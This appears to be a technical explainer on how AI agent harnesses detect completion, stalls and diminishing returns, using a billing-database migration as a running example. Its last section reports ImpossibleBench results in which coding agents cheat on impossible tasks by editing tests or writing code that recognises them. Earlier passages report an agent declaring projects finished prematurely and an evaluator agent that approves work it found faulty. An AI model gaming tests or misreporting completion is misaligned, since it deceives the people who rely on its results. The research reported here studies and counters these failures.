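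The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues reviewed alerts from two other detection methods, they found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan identifies loops that could run indefinitely, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The NVIDIA loop, for example, will usually end after one call if the model usually returns a proper reply.

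A hard limit guarantees that the agent stops, but reaching it doesn't mean the work is finished. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) combines a hard limit with two checks for completion: first signs that take little compute to detect, then a quality score that takes more. The limit applies regardless of the results of these checks.

### Checking completion after every round

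AgentLoop, from Zheng and colleagues, tries to recognise completion before the agent reaches its limit. After each round of model and tool calls, a verifier model reads the request, the draft answer and a short summary of the evidence. It reports whether the answer is complete (*a<sub>t</sub>*), what evidence is missing, whether the agent needs another tool call (*n<sub>t</sub>*), how confident the verifier is, and whether anything has gone wrong, such as conflicting results. The request counts as closed when

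$$C_t = \mathbf{1}\{a_t = 1 \ \text{and} \ n_t = 0\}$$

equals 1, which means that the answer is complete and no further tool call is needed.

Ordinary code separately compares the latest tool calls and results with those of the previous round. If both are nearly the same, another round is unlikely to add much. The controller then chooses among three actions:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Evidence is missing or contradictory | Continue working |
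| The evidence is sufficient but the answer is incomplete | Write the answer from the existing evidence |
| The request is closed, and either the last round added nothing or the verifier is confident enough | Stop |

Low gain alone isn't enough reason to stop. If the migration agent counts the new database's invoices twice and gets 11,960 each time, it has learned only that the number isn't changing. The verifier still has to check that number against the old database, which has 12,000 invoices.

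Zheng and colleagues compared AgentLoop with three existing agent systems (AutoGen, LangGraph and a reflection-based method) on tool use, question answering and multi-step workflows. AgentLoop used up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 77% fewer rounds than the systems that used the most. The paper criticises agents that stop at a fixed limit or on the model's own assessment that the work is finished, but it didn't test either rule separately, so the reductions reflect differences between whole systems. With the larger of the two models tested, AgentLoop wasn't always the most accurate.

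In a more informative test, the researchers removed the completion controls. On ToolBench, a set of tasks requiring several tools, the average number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 7.4 and accuracy fell from 94% to 61%. On multi-step workflows, rounds rose from 4.2 to 6.9 and accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. However, the researchers also removed the step that assembles the final answer, which could explain much of the loss in accuracy.

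The verifier makes mistakes. On 96 hand-labelled requests, chosen to include many difficult ones, its precision was 84%, so about one in six positive verdicts was wrong. It also reads a summary instead of the full record. If the summary leaves out the 40 rejected invoices, the verifier may close the request without them.

### Completion in long-running coding harnesses

When a coding agent works for hours, the conversation can outgrow its context window, so the completion criteria need to be stored elsewhere. The harness Anthropic described in November 2025 stores them in files. According to AI Engineer (2026), an initial agent turns a short request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its test. Later sessions read a progress file and continue the work. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite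 it than ordinary formatted text.

The blog mejba.me reports that the list contained a couple of hundred features. Each session took one feature and changed its flag only after testing it in a browser as a user would. The design was partly a response to Claude declaring whole projects finished far too early. The checklist is fixed, but the agent still changes the flags itself.

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which a separate agent judges whether the work is finished. Before each stage, the agent that writes the code proposes what it will build and how to test it. An evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. One stage of a game-making program had 27 criteria. After the coding agent builds the stage, the evaluator clicks through the running program, checks the database and scores the work. If any score falls below a set threshold,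 the stage fails and the coding agent has to fix it.

The separation didn't immediately make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real faults, then concluded they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times. Anthropic still found it easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the coding agent critical of its own work.

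For the game-making program, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. In the full harness's version they did, although the character got stuck behind a wall it couldn't jump over. Each system was run once, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the full harness included a planning agent that made the project more ambitious.

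Some other developers use a simpler approach, the "Ralph Wiggum" method, in which a script keeps sending the agent back to work. This prevents the agent from ending the job too early, but the script needs its own completion check and limit.

The right amount of checking also changes with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared the end of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that handed the work to a fresh agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, which made the resets unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, the engineer replaced the evaluation after each stage with one at the end of the build.

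That later check still found problems. The agents spent about four hours and $124 building a music production program. In its second round of feedback, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. For the migration, a script can compare the two databases for almost nothing, so the firm has little reason to drop that check, even if a newer model rarely fails it.

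## How does it notice that it is stuck and change strategy?

When the load fails on Wednesday, a completion check shows that the work isn't finished, but not whether the agent should run the load again or try something else. The agent has to persist through some errors to finish anything, but if it never reconsiders, it can use up its whole budget on a command that cannot work. Researchers studied this trade-off in small simulated worlds long before language models. Current systems mostly handle it by making a new plan when they detect a particular sign of trouble, such as a repeated action or a failed check.

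### When to drop a goal

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out when a committed agent can drop a goal, and *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarises the conditions. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a "relativized" commitment can also drop the goal when it believes a specified condition holds, for example that the reason for the goal no longer applies.

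The agent can drop the subgoal of merging the duplicate customers once it has merged every pair, or if it finds that the old records don't contain enough information to match the duplicates. It can also drop the subgoal if the owner decides to type in a fresh customer list, because merging then serves no purpose. In the last two cases the agent still has to move the billing records, so it needs a new plan unless the whole job is abandoned, which is a separate decision.

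These conditions depend on what the agent believes. If it blames the network each time the load fails, it will never conclude that the command can't work. The conditions also don't specify how often to check them, and checking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions.

### Bold and cautious agents

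Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes that appear and disappear as it works. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

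Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents spent much of their time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they stopped heading for holes that had vanished and noticed new ones.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack, one of Tileworld's designers, repeated the experiment in a more complicated version of Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could pursue several kinds of goal. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

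The benefit of commitment first grew as the world sped up, then shrank. In a slow world, an agent has time to reconsider and still finish its tasks. In a faster one, it has less time for both, so commitment helps more. But in a very fast world the agent can complete only a few tasks, and a committed agent may miss the best of them. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack didn't find a rate of change at which the cautious agent did better, possibly because Pollack's form of commitment lets an agent interrupt its plan for an option that looks important enough.

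Suppose the migration loads 120 batches that take two minutes each, and reconsidering the plan takes one minute. An agent that reconsiders after every batch adds two hours to a four-hour load. An agent that never reconsiders loses three hours if the database rejects everything after the 30th batch. Reconsidering after every tenth batch adds 12 minutes and limits that loss to about 20 minutes.

A language-model agent can often do better than checking at any fixed interval, because noticing a problem can take much less computation than thinking about it. Ordinary code can check the result of every batch with very little computation and call the model only when something looks wrong.

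### Magentic-One's stall counter

Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One is an early example of an orchestrator with an explicit rule for replanning. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes two loops, each with its own written record, or ledger.

In the outer loop, the orchestrator keeps the task ledger. When a request arrives, it lists the facts it has, those it needs to look up, those it can work out, and some educated guesses. It then writes a plan that assigns steps to its team of agents, which can browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

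The inner loop carries out the plan. In each round, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. The orchestrator carries on with the current plan until the counter exceeds two. It then leaves the inner loop, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. The limit gives the team a chance to recover from small errors without starting over.

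In the migration, Wednesday might go like this:

| Round | Result | Repeating? | Progress? | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database rejects the load because a customer number appears twice | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | A subagent runs the same command and gets the same error | Yes | No | 2 |
| 3 | It reconnects to the database, runs the command again and gets the same error | Yes | No | 3 |

The counter has now passed two, so the orchestrator stops retrying. It records that the error comes from duplicate customers, not the connection, and writes a plan to merge the duplicates before the next load.

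After every change of plan, all the agents clear their contexts. This keeps the failed attempts from influencing the next ones, but it also erases anything the orchestrator didn't write down. Suppose a subagent noticed that two of the duplicates show different balances. If that isn't in the ledger, the next subagent may merge them without asking the owner.

The counter also counts all rounds equally. Three failed queries might waste a few seconds, while three failed four-hour loads would waste twelve hours. A developer could set a lower limit for slow or expensive steps, or limit the time or money spent without progress.

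To test the orchestrator's contribution, Fourney and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next. Performance on GAIA, whose questions need web searches and files, fell by 31%. This is a relative drop, since the full system with the same model, GPT-4o, answered only about 32% of GAIA's test questions correctly. The simpler orchestrator had no ledgers, plan, loop detection or way to give agents explicit instructions, so the result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the stall counter helped.

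The counter also relies on the model to judge whether it is making progress, and the telecom-support experiments showed that models can be poor at this in the middle of a task.

### Loop-triggered routing

Ordinary code can detect one kind of stall without calling a model, by counting how often the agent repeats an action in the same situation. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses such a count to decide which of two models controls the agent. Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores the available actions without writing out its reasoning, has control by default. A slower language model takes over briefly when Jev gets stuck.

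Their method, LoopRoute, reduces each situation to a short description *k*, which might include the agent's location, its possessions and the available actions. The harness counts how many times the agent has already taken action *a* in that situation, written *N*(*k*, *a*). It intercepts Jev's next choice if

$$N(k,a) \geq 2.$$

The language model then takes two actions and hands control back. If Jev gets stuck again later, the language model can step in again.

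In one test, the agent had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When Jev was about to examine the closed microwave for the third time, the language model took over, opened it and removed the tomato. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it had not finished by the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with Jev alone and with seven language models that controlled every step. They also tried two ways of blocking Jev's repeated actions without calling a language model:

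| Success rate | Jev alone | Jev with repeats blocked (better method) | LoopRoute (average) | Language model throughout (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MapReader (finding and fetching objects) | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| TextWorld (cooking) | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% |

LoopRoute cost 31% to 71% less than using the language model throughout, depending on the benchmark, and took 31% to 67% less model time.

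On MapReader, blocking repeated actions cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to about 40, but most of the tasks where the agent had been looping remained unsolved. LoopRoute allowed 282 excess repetitions with one of its language models, but succeeded far more often. An agent that can't repeat a bad action may choose another bad one, so it also needs a way to find a better one.

The timing of the help also seems to matter. In another test, the harness called the language model at random steps, about as often as LoopRoute did. With random help, the success rate was 74% on MapReader and 75% on cooking, compared with 99% and 86% with LoopRoute. But the random version gave the language model only one action at a time, so part of the difference may come from LoopRoute's longer turns.

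In a small test, an agent solved 53 of 60 tasks when the intervention came after two repetitions, but only 47 when it came after three. The agent also made more requests to the language model when the intervention came after three, perhaps because it was harder to rescue by then. When the intervention came after a single occurrence, the agent again solved 53 tasks, but made about a fifth more requests than it did with two.

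LoopRoute's main weakness appeared in the cooking games, where one wrong action can ruin an ingredient for good. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games when it controlled every step, but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. A loop detector can't prevent such a mistake, because nothing has repeated yet. Similarly, a loop detector could stop the migration agent from running the same failed load all night, but preventing it from deleting the old database would require a check before the action.

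The method also depends on how the harness describes a situation. If the description includes the time, no situation repeats, so the harness never detects a loop. The harness would also miss an agent that tries the load with 500 invoices per batch, then 499, then 498, because each command is slightly different. Magentic-One's question about progress could catch this kind of stall if the model answers it correctly.

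### Replanning after a failed audit

An agent can also go wrong without stalling, when each step succeeds but the work rests on bad evidence. Clarus, a system for coordinating research agents, checks for this by auditing the results of each subtask (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *Clarus*, 2026). It has three kinds of audit: fixed rules, such as whether the output is empty; a language model's judgement of the output's quality; and a comparison of several independent outputs for the same subtask. If an audit finds a serious problem, the system can repair the current phase, return to an earlier one or ask a person.

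In the researchers' example, eight agents wrote a paper about a new benchmark, working through 30 tasks in six phases. During the experiment phase, one task cross-checked records from earlier runs. The task scored 0 in the audit because the origin of some of the software was unclear and there wasn't enough evidence. The system paused, replaced the phase's task graph with a repaired version and continued. No person approved the change, because the project's settings let the system accept its own recommendation.

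Guo and colleagues present this single run as evidence that the parts of Clarus can work together in a complete workflow, not that it does better research than other systems. They didn't compare Clarus with a system that lacked audits, or measure how often its audits were right. An audit that missed a problem would let the agents continue with bad evidence, and one that raised a false alarm would make them redo good work.

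In the migration, comparing totals could serve as an audit. Suppose the load finishes without an error but 40 invoices are missing. Rerunning the comparison alone would give the same result, so the controller should add tasks to find the missing invoices, load them and compare again.

### Getting stuck on one approach

An agent can be stuck even while its results keep improving. Suppose it spends Thursday adjusting the batch size. Each change makes the load 2% faster, but the database has an import tool that would finish it in minutes. The agent never repeats itself or fails a check, and it can truthfully report progress.

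Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmResearch*, find that coding agents tend to get stuck on one approach to long, open-ended problems. They suggest two causes. First, an agent's context fills up with small refinements to that approach, which makes it less likely to try a different one. Second, many agents edit a single copy of a program, keeping changes that improve the score and undoing the rest, so they discard a new approach that starts out worse than the polished old one before they can develop it.

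SwarmResearch gives every attempt its own copy of the program, called a branch. An orchestrator sees a summary of all the attempts and chooses which one a new subagent should extend. It can also send a subagent back to the original program. Most subagents start with a fresh context, so earlier attempts have less influence on them.

To test the value of these choices, Virk and colleagues built a version in which the orchestrator could only pick a branch. It couldn't suggest ideas or write instructions. They compared it with fixed schedules that ran a set number of agents side by side for a set number of rounds, such as 15 agents for four rounds. Both methods had 60 attempts in total. The table shows the best of five fixed schedules for each problem, averaged over three runs:

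| Problem | Better score is | Best fixed schedule | Orchestrator picks the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation (mathematics) | Lower | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing | Higher | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Cloudcast (computer systems) | Lower | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Transaction scheduling | Higher | 3,775 | 4,049 |

The orchestrator did better than the best fixed schedule on four of the five problems and nearly matched it on the fifth, while adding only 7.7% to the output tokens. It had an advantage because it could start with many approaches and then spend more rounds on the promising ones. On signal processing, its longest chain of improvements had eight steps, compared with four for the best fixed schedule.

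The comparison favours the fixed schedules in one way, because a user wouldn't know in advance which of the five was best. But the orchestrator ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the subagents in both methods ran on Minimax-M2.5, which struggled to do the orchestrator's job, so the result may not hold for an orchestrator no stronger than its subagents. Three runs per problem is also a small sample.

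A longer run of the full system shows why starting over can help. The task was to speed up a program that generates text with a language model. The original program was already 1.68 times as fast as the standard method. After about 12 hours, a single coding agent had reached 1.80 times. SwarmResearch reached 4.58 times, but its accuracy on test questions was 60.6%, compared with 65.8% for the standard method. Its most effective change, processing several texts at once, came from the 23rd subagent to finish. That subagent had started again from the original program after others had developed different approaches at length.

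An orchestrator can settle on one approach too. With minimal instructions, SwarmResearch's orchestrator gradually moved all its subagents onto the leading solution and told them which ideas to try. Virk and colleagues had to write instructions against both behaviors. Even then, the orchestrator had trouble identifying what limited the current solutions and directing subagents to those problems.

### Card-sorting tests

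The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard psychological test of whether people can give up a rule that has stopped working. A person matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match is right. After a while the rule changes without warning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapts the test for language models and measures two kinds of error. A perseverative response returns to a rule that the feedback has already ruled out, which corresponds to sticking with a bad plan. Failure to maintain set corresponds to drifting away from a good plan, and is measured by mistakes made after the model has learned the new rule, defined as three correct answers in a row.

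Results with language models conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a text version of the test and found every model substantially less accurate than people. The models didn't make fewer perseverative errors as they gained experience with a new rule. But *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports that models that can process images match people on the test. The outcome may depend on the model and on how researchers present the task.

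*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) brought the test closer to an agent's work by replacing the cards with tools. The agent handled 90 scheduling requests in a row and could choose among three groups of tools that were described as doing the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others failed. The group that worked changed without notice.

Ye calculated the share of calls that went to the working tool group after each change, then multiplied these shares to get set-shifting accuracy. An agent that always called the working group plus one other would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes, even if it completed every request. Ye therefore reported completed requests separately. Ye also tested a prompt that told the agent to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure.

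| Model | Requests completed after a switch to a group that had never worked before | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, switching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had low accuracy with the ordinary prompt because it kept calling several groups for the same request. These usually included the group that worked, so it usually completed the request but made unnecessary calls. The other models more often left out the working group. The switching prompt greatly improved accuracy for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they could follow the evidence when told to. It made little difference for the other two, which may need a harness that makes the switch for them.

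Failures are unusually easy to notice in these tests because the agent learns immediately whether each choice worked. The right alternative is always one of a few visible options, and in Ye's test the agent also kept its entire history in context. A model that still sticks with a failing strategy under these conditions will probably have more trouble on a long job, but a good score is weaker evidence that a model will do well on one. In the migration, the agent could misread the dates on Tuesday and see no sign of it until the owner reviews overdue bills on Friday. It would then have to work out which of many earlier steps was wrong.

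The tests also reward switching, which isn't always right. It makes sense to rerun a load that failed because of a dropped connection, but not one that failed because of a duplicate customer number. An agent that followed Ye's switching prompt literally would abandon the load in both cases.

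## When is further effort no longer worth its cost?

An agent can follow a sound plan, make steady progress and still spend more than the remaining improvement is worth. Suppose the old billing system stored each customer's address as one line of text, and the migration agent writes a script that splits it into street, town and postcode. On a sample of addresses, the script scores 70 points out of 100. Each extra point saves the firm $1 in manual corrections. Another attempt at the script costs $3 and has a 20% chance of reaching 90 points. Otherwise the score doesn't improve, and the agent keeps the current script.

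### The basic rule

Call the best score so far *b*, the score of the next attempt *X* and the cost of that attempt *c*. Because the agent keeps the better version, the attempt gains *X* − *b* if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. With a point worth $1, the agent should continue while

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-b,\ 0)\big] > c.$$

| Best score so far | Expected improvement | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
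| 70 | 0.2 × 20 = $4 | $3 | Continue |
| 75 | 0.2 × 15 = $3 | $3 | Either |
| 80 | 0.2 × 10 = $2 | $3 | Stop |

Money already spent doesn't appear in the formula. At 80 points the agent should stop, whether it got there for $3 or for $60.

If every attempt at 70 points has a 20% chance of success, a failure doesn't change the formula either. The agent should keep trying until it succeeds, which takes five attempts on average and costs $15 for a $20 improvement. But a failure often shows that the approach is worse than it looked. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the approach suits these addresses. If it does, each attempt has an 80% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 20% chance of success. After one failure, the chance that the approach suits the addresses drops to about 6%, and the next attempt has only a 5% chance of success. Its expected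 improvement is $1, less than the $3 it costs, so the agent should stop.

### Choosing among several options

The break-even score of 75 is called the option's reservation value. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman used such values to solve a harder problem, in which a searcher has several options with different costs and prospects. The searcher tries them in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when the best result so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation value. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as an order fixed in advance and a stopping point that depends on the results.

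The right order can be surprising. Suppose the address script scores only 60, and the agent has two options:

- Rewriting the script costs $3 and has a 20% chance of reaching 90, so its reservation value is 75.
- Adding a postcode directory costs $1 and is certain to reach 70, so its reservation value is 69.

Under Weitzman's rule, the agent tries the rewrite first, even though the rewrite alone gains $3 after costs and the directory alone gains $9. The agent can still buy the directory if the rewrite fails, and doesn't have to if it works. Starting with the rewrite gains $10.20 on average, compared with $10.00 for starting with the directory. The proof assumes that the agent can try each option once, that the result of one option reveals nothing about the others, and that the agent can always go back to its best result.

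### The value of computation

Thinking also uses tokens and time. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to an agent's own deliberation. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice, minus the cost of computing. A computation that can't change the choice is therefore not worth doing.

In the earlier example, the agent could choose between a $20 loading script, which works 80% of the time and has an expected cost of $32, and a reliable method that costs $45. Suppose a trial run on a copy of the database would show for certain whether the script will work. The agent could then use the script in the 80% of cases where it works and the reliable method in the rest, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 = $25. The trial is worth up to $32 − $25 = $7, so the agent should run it if it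 costs $3.

If the slow method cost $90, the same trial would be worth nothing. The agent would choose the script even if the script were certain to fail, since a failed run costs $80 including the clean-up.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The basic rule is to stop when stopping now is better than making exactly one more attempt. This rule is optimal if, once the next attempt isn't worth its cost, no later attempt will be either. The address script meets this condition when every attempt has the same cost and the same chance of success, because the best score so far never falls and so the expected improvement from another attempt never grows.

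The rule can make an agent stop too early when a worthless step makes a valuable one possible. Suppose installing a database's import tool costs $3 and achieves nothing by itself, but running it then costs another $3 and saves $10. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees a $3 loss and stops, though looking two steps ahead would show a $4 gain.

For a fixed sequence of steps whose values add up, Feng and colleagues give a rule that avoids this mistake. If step *r* has expected value *v<sub>r</sub>* and cost *c<sub>r</sub>*, in the same units, then after *t* steps the agent should continue if

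$$\max_{k>t}\ \sum_{r=t+1}^{k}\big(v_r-c_r\big) > 0.$$

At least one longer sequence must be worth all the resources it uses. Learning can also justify a step that doesn't look worthwhile. For example, an attempt with little chance of success may be worth making if it would reveal which of several resource-intensive approaches can work.

### What fixed limits waste

All of these rules need estimates of value and probability that most controllers don't have, so developers usually rely on a fixed limit on turns, tokens or money. A fixed limit needs no estimates and lets the firm know the most it can lose.

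A fixed limit on attempts can be too low for one job and too high for another. Suppose the harness allows three more attempts at the address script, each with an independent 20% chance of reaching 90 points. The agent uses 2.44 attempts on average, because it stops when it succeeds. If the script starts at 70 points, each attempt gains $1 on average after costs, so the agent can expect to gain $2.44 under the limit, compared with $5 if it continued until it succeeded. If the script starts at 80, each attempt loses $1 on average, so the agent can expect to lose $2.44 under the same limit.

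Feng and colleagues measured this kind of waste in simulated retail support, where the harness chose how many tools to give an agent. The best single number for all tasks was five, but the best number for individual tasks ranged from three to seven. The payoff was task value minus tool costs. Giving every task five tools scored 0.300, while choosing the best number for each task in hindsight scored 0.513.

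### Predicting the remaining gain

One way to do better than a fixed limit is to learn the expected improvement from past runs. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, do this for agents that make repeated attempts at a task and keep the best result. Their controller estimates

$$g(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y-r,\ 0)\mid h\big],$$

where *h* is the history of the current attempt, *Y* is the score it would reach if it continued, and *r* is the score it has to beat. This is the left side of the basic rule, updated as the attempt unfolds.

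The controller works as follows:

1. At set checkpoints, such as after 2, 6 and 10 steps, ordinary code summarises the attempt. The summary covers the wording of the task and the actions so far, along with figures such as the share of steps used, recent changes in score and repeated actions.
2. A set of 128 decision trees, trained on complete past attempts, predicts the remaining gain over ten reference scores from 0 to 0.9.
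3. The controller reads off the gain for the actual score to beat. If the predicted gain is 0.20 over a score of 0.5 and 0.14 over 0.6, it is 0.17 over 0.55.
4. If the gain is at or below a threshold, the controller abandons the attempt. A new attempt then starts from the beginning, if any remain.

In the main version, each attempt has to beat the best score so far, so an attempt heading for a decent result can still be pointless if an earlier one scored just as high.

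Zhao and colleagues use a threshold in place of the cost *c*. To set it, they choose an acceptable loss in quality, such as 2%, replay recorded attempts at a separate set of tasks, and pick the threshold that uses the fewest tokens without exceeding that loss.

They tested the controller with three models in three text-based environments: ScienceWorld (science experiments), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping). The table compares it with running up to 15 attempts in full, at an allowed loss of 2%:

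| Environment | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 96.1% of quality kept, 48.5% of tokens saved | 98.2% kept, 38.2% saved | 97.7% kept, 44.8% saved |
| ALFWorld | 97.1% kept, 72.6% saved | 97.5% kept, 65.0% saved | 98.8% kept, 51.4% saved |
| WebShop | 95.5% kept, 37.2% saved | 97.6% kept, 38.4% saved | 98.3% kept, 68.0% saved |

The savings were large, but in six of the nine cases the loss on new tasks exceeded the 2% limit. With a 10% limit, the controller saved 46% to 84% of tokens and kept 85% to 95% of quality.

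Zhao and colleagues also compared GainCtrl with a monitor, adapted from another system, that predicts whether an attempt will fail. GainCtrl needed 6% to 68% fewer tokens to reach the same quality, although the researchers chose the quality targets after seeing the test results. Predicting failure is slightly different from predicting improvement. An attempt that will never fully succeed may still beat the best score so far, and one that will probably succeed adds little if the agent already has a nearly perfect result.

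Checking an attempt takes about 7 to 12 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the check is easily worth running. But the controller needs records of attempts at similar tasks and usually some sign of progress during the attempt. A company could collect these records if it runs thousands of migrations, but not if it migrates only once.

The results come from replaying recorded attempts and cutting them short, without running the agents live. This is probably a fair approximation because every new attempt starts from scratch. A bigger limitation is that GainCtrl decides only when to abandon an attempt. The whole job still ends at a perfect score or after a fixed number of attempts.

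### Deciding how many tools to provide

Feng and colleagues apply the same trade-off to choosing an agent's tools before the work starts. Extra tools take up context, add expense and may expose private data, but an agent without a tool it needs will usually fail. Their method, CAM-DF, goes down a list of tools that another component has ranked by relevance, deciding after each one whether to stop or add the next.

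Suppose the migration needs a tool for exporting the old records and another for importing them. The ranked list is export, email, import and web search. Success is worth 1 and each tool costs 0.1:

| Tools provided | Payoff if it stops | Best payoff if it continues | Right decision | Loss from the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | Continue | 0.7 |
| Export | −0.1 | 0.7 | Continue | 0.8 |
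| Export, email | −0.2 | 0.7 | Continue | 0.9 |
| Export, email, import | 0.7 | 0.6 | Stop | 0.1 |

A controller that looked only one tool ahead would provide none, because the export tool is useless without the import tool.

The last column shows why counting mistakes isn't enough. Stopping one tool too early loses 0.9, while providing one tool too many loses 0.1. Feng and colleagues prove that these losses account exactly for the controller's regret, the difference between the best possible payoff and the payoff it gets:

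$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t}\,|\Delta_t|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong decision at } t\}.$$

Here Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the payoff from stopping after *t* tools minus the best payoff from continuing, and the sum covers the decisions the controller actually makes. If the controller runs several tools past the best stopping point, each unnecessary step can add to the regret.

The theorem suggests how to train the controller. Past tasks whose necessary tools are known provide the right decisions and the loss from each mistake. CAM-DF trains a simple classifier on these tasks and weights each mistake by its loss, so training prioritizes avoiding the mistakes with the largest losses.

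An agent can't decide which tools to get from relevance alone when the tools have different costs. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to the expected value of the task and costs 0.8, while another adds 0.3 and costs 0.1. The agent should get the second tool but not the first. Any rule that uses only relevance scores and accepts the second tool must also accept the first.

On the 67 retail tasks, with equal tool costs, CAM-DF scored 0.400. A controller that predicted whether the agent had enough tools scored 0.352, and using a fixed number of tools, chosen on separate tasks, scored 0.277. On 28 airline tasks, a simple rule based on relevance divided by cost did slightly better than CAM-DF, though that sample is too small to establish which is better.

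In live retail tests, agents with CAM-DF received an average of 4.4 of the seven information tools and succeeded on 67% of tasks. Agents with all seven succeeded on 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing one necessary tool cut success from 67% to 24%, which supports the large penalty for stopping early. However, CAM-DF chooses the tools before the agent uses any of them, so it can't add one that the agent later finds it needs.

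### When the task can't be done

Further work on an impossible task has an expected improvement of zero, so the agent should stop at once. But an impossible task can look like a hard one, and the agent may be able to raise its score without doing the work. Suppose a test for the migration requires a merged customer's balance to be both $400 and $550, because the old system had two entries for that customer. No correct load can pass this test, but the agent could pass it by editing the test or by writing code that returns a different balance each time the test reads it.

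In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

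GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks among software repairs from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test, counted how often the test had called it, or made an object compare as equal to anything. Agents cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

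Clearer instructions reduced cheating, but much more on simple tasks. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On software repairs with conflicting tests, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

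Letting agents resubmit after a failure used more tokens and also increased cheating. Averaged over the models, it raised success on the solvable repairs from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

The most useful change for OpenAI's models was giving them an explicit way to stop. Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a set phrase asking for human intervention if they found an error in the task, and the harness ended the run when they did. On conflicting repairs, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

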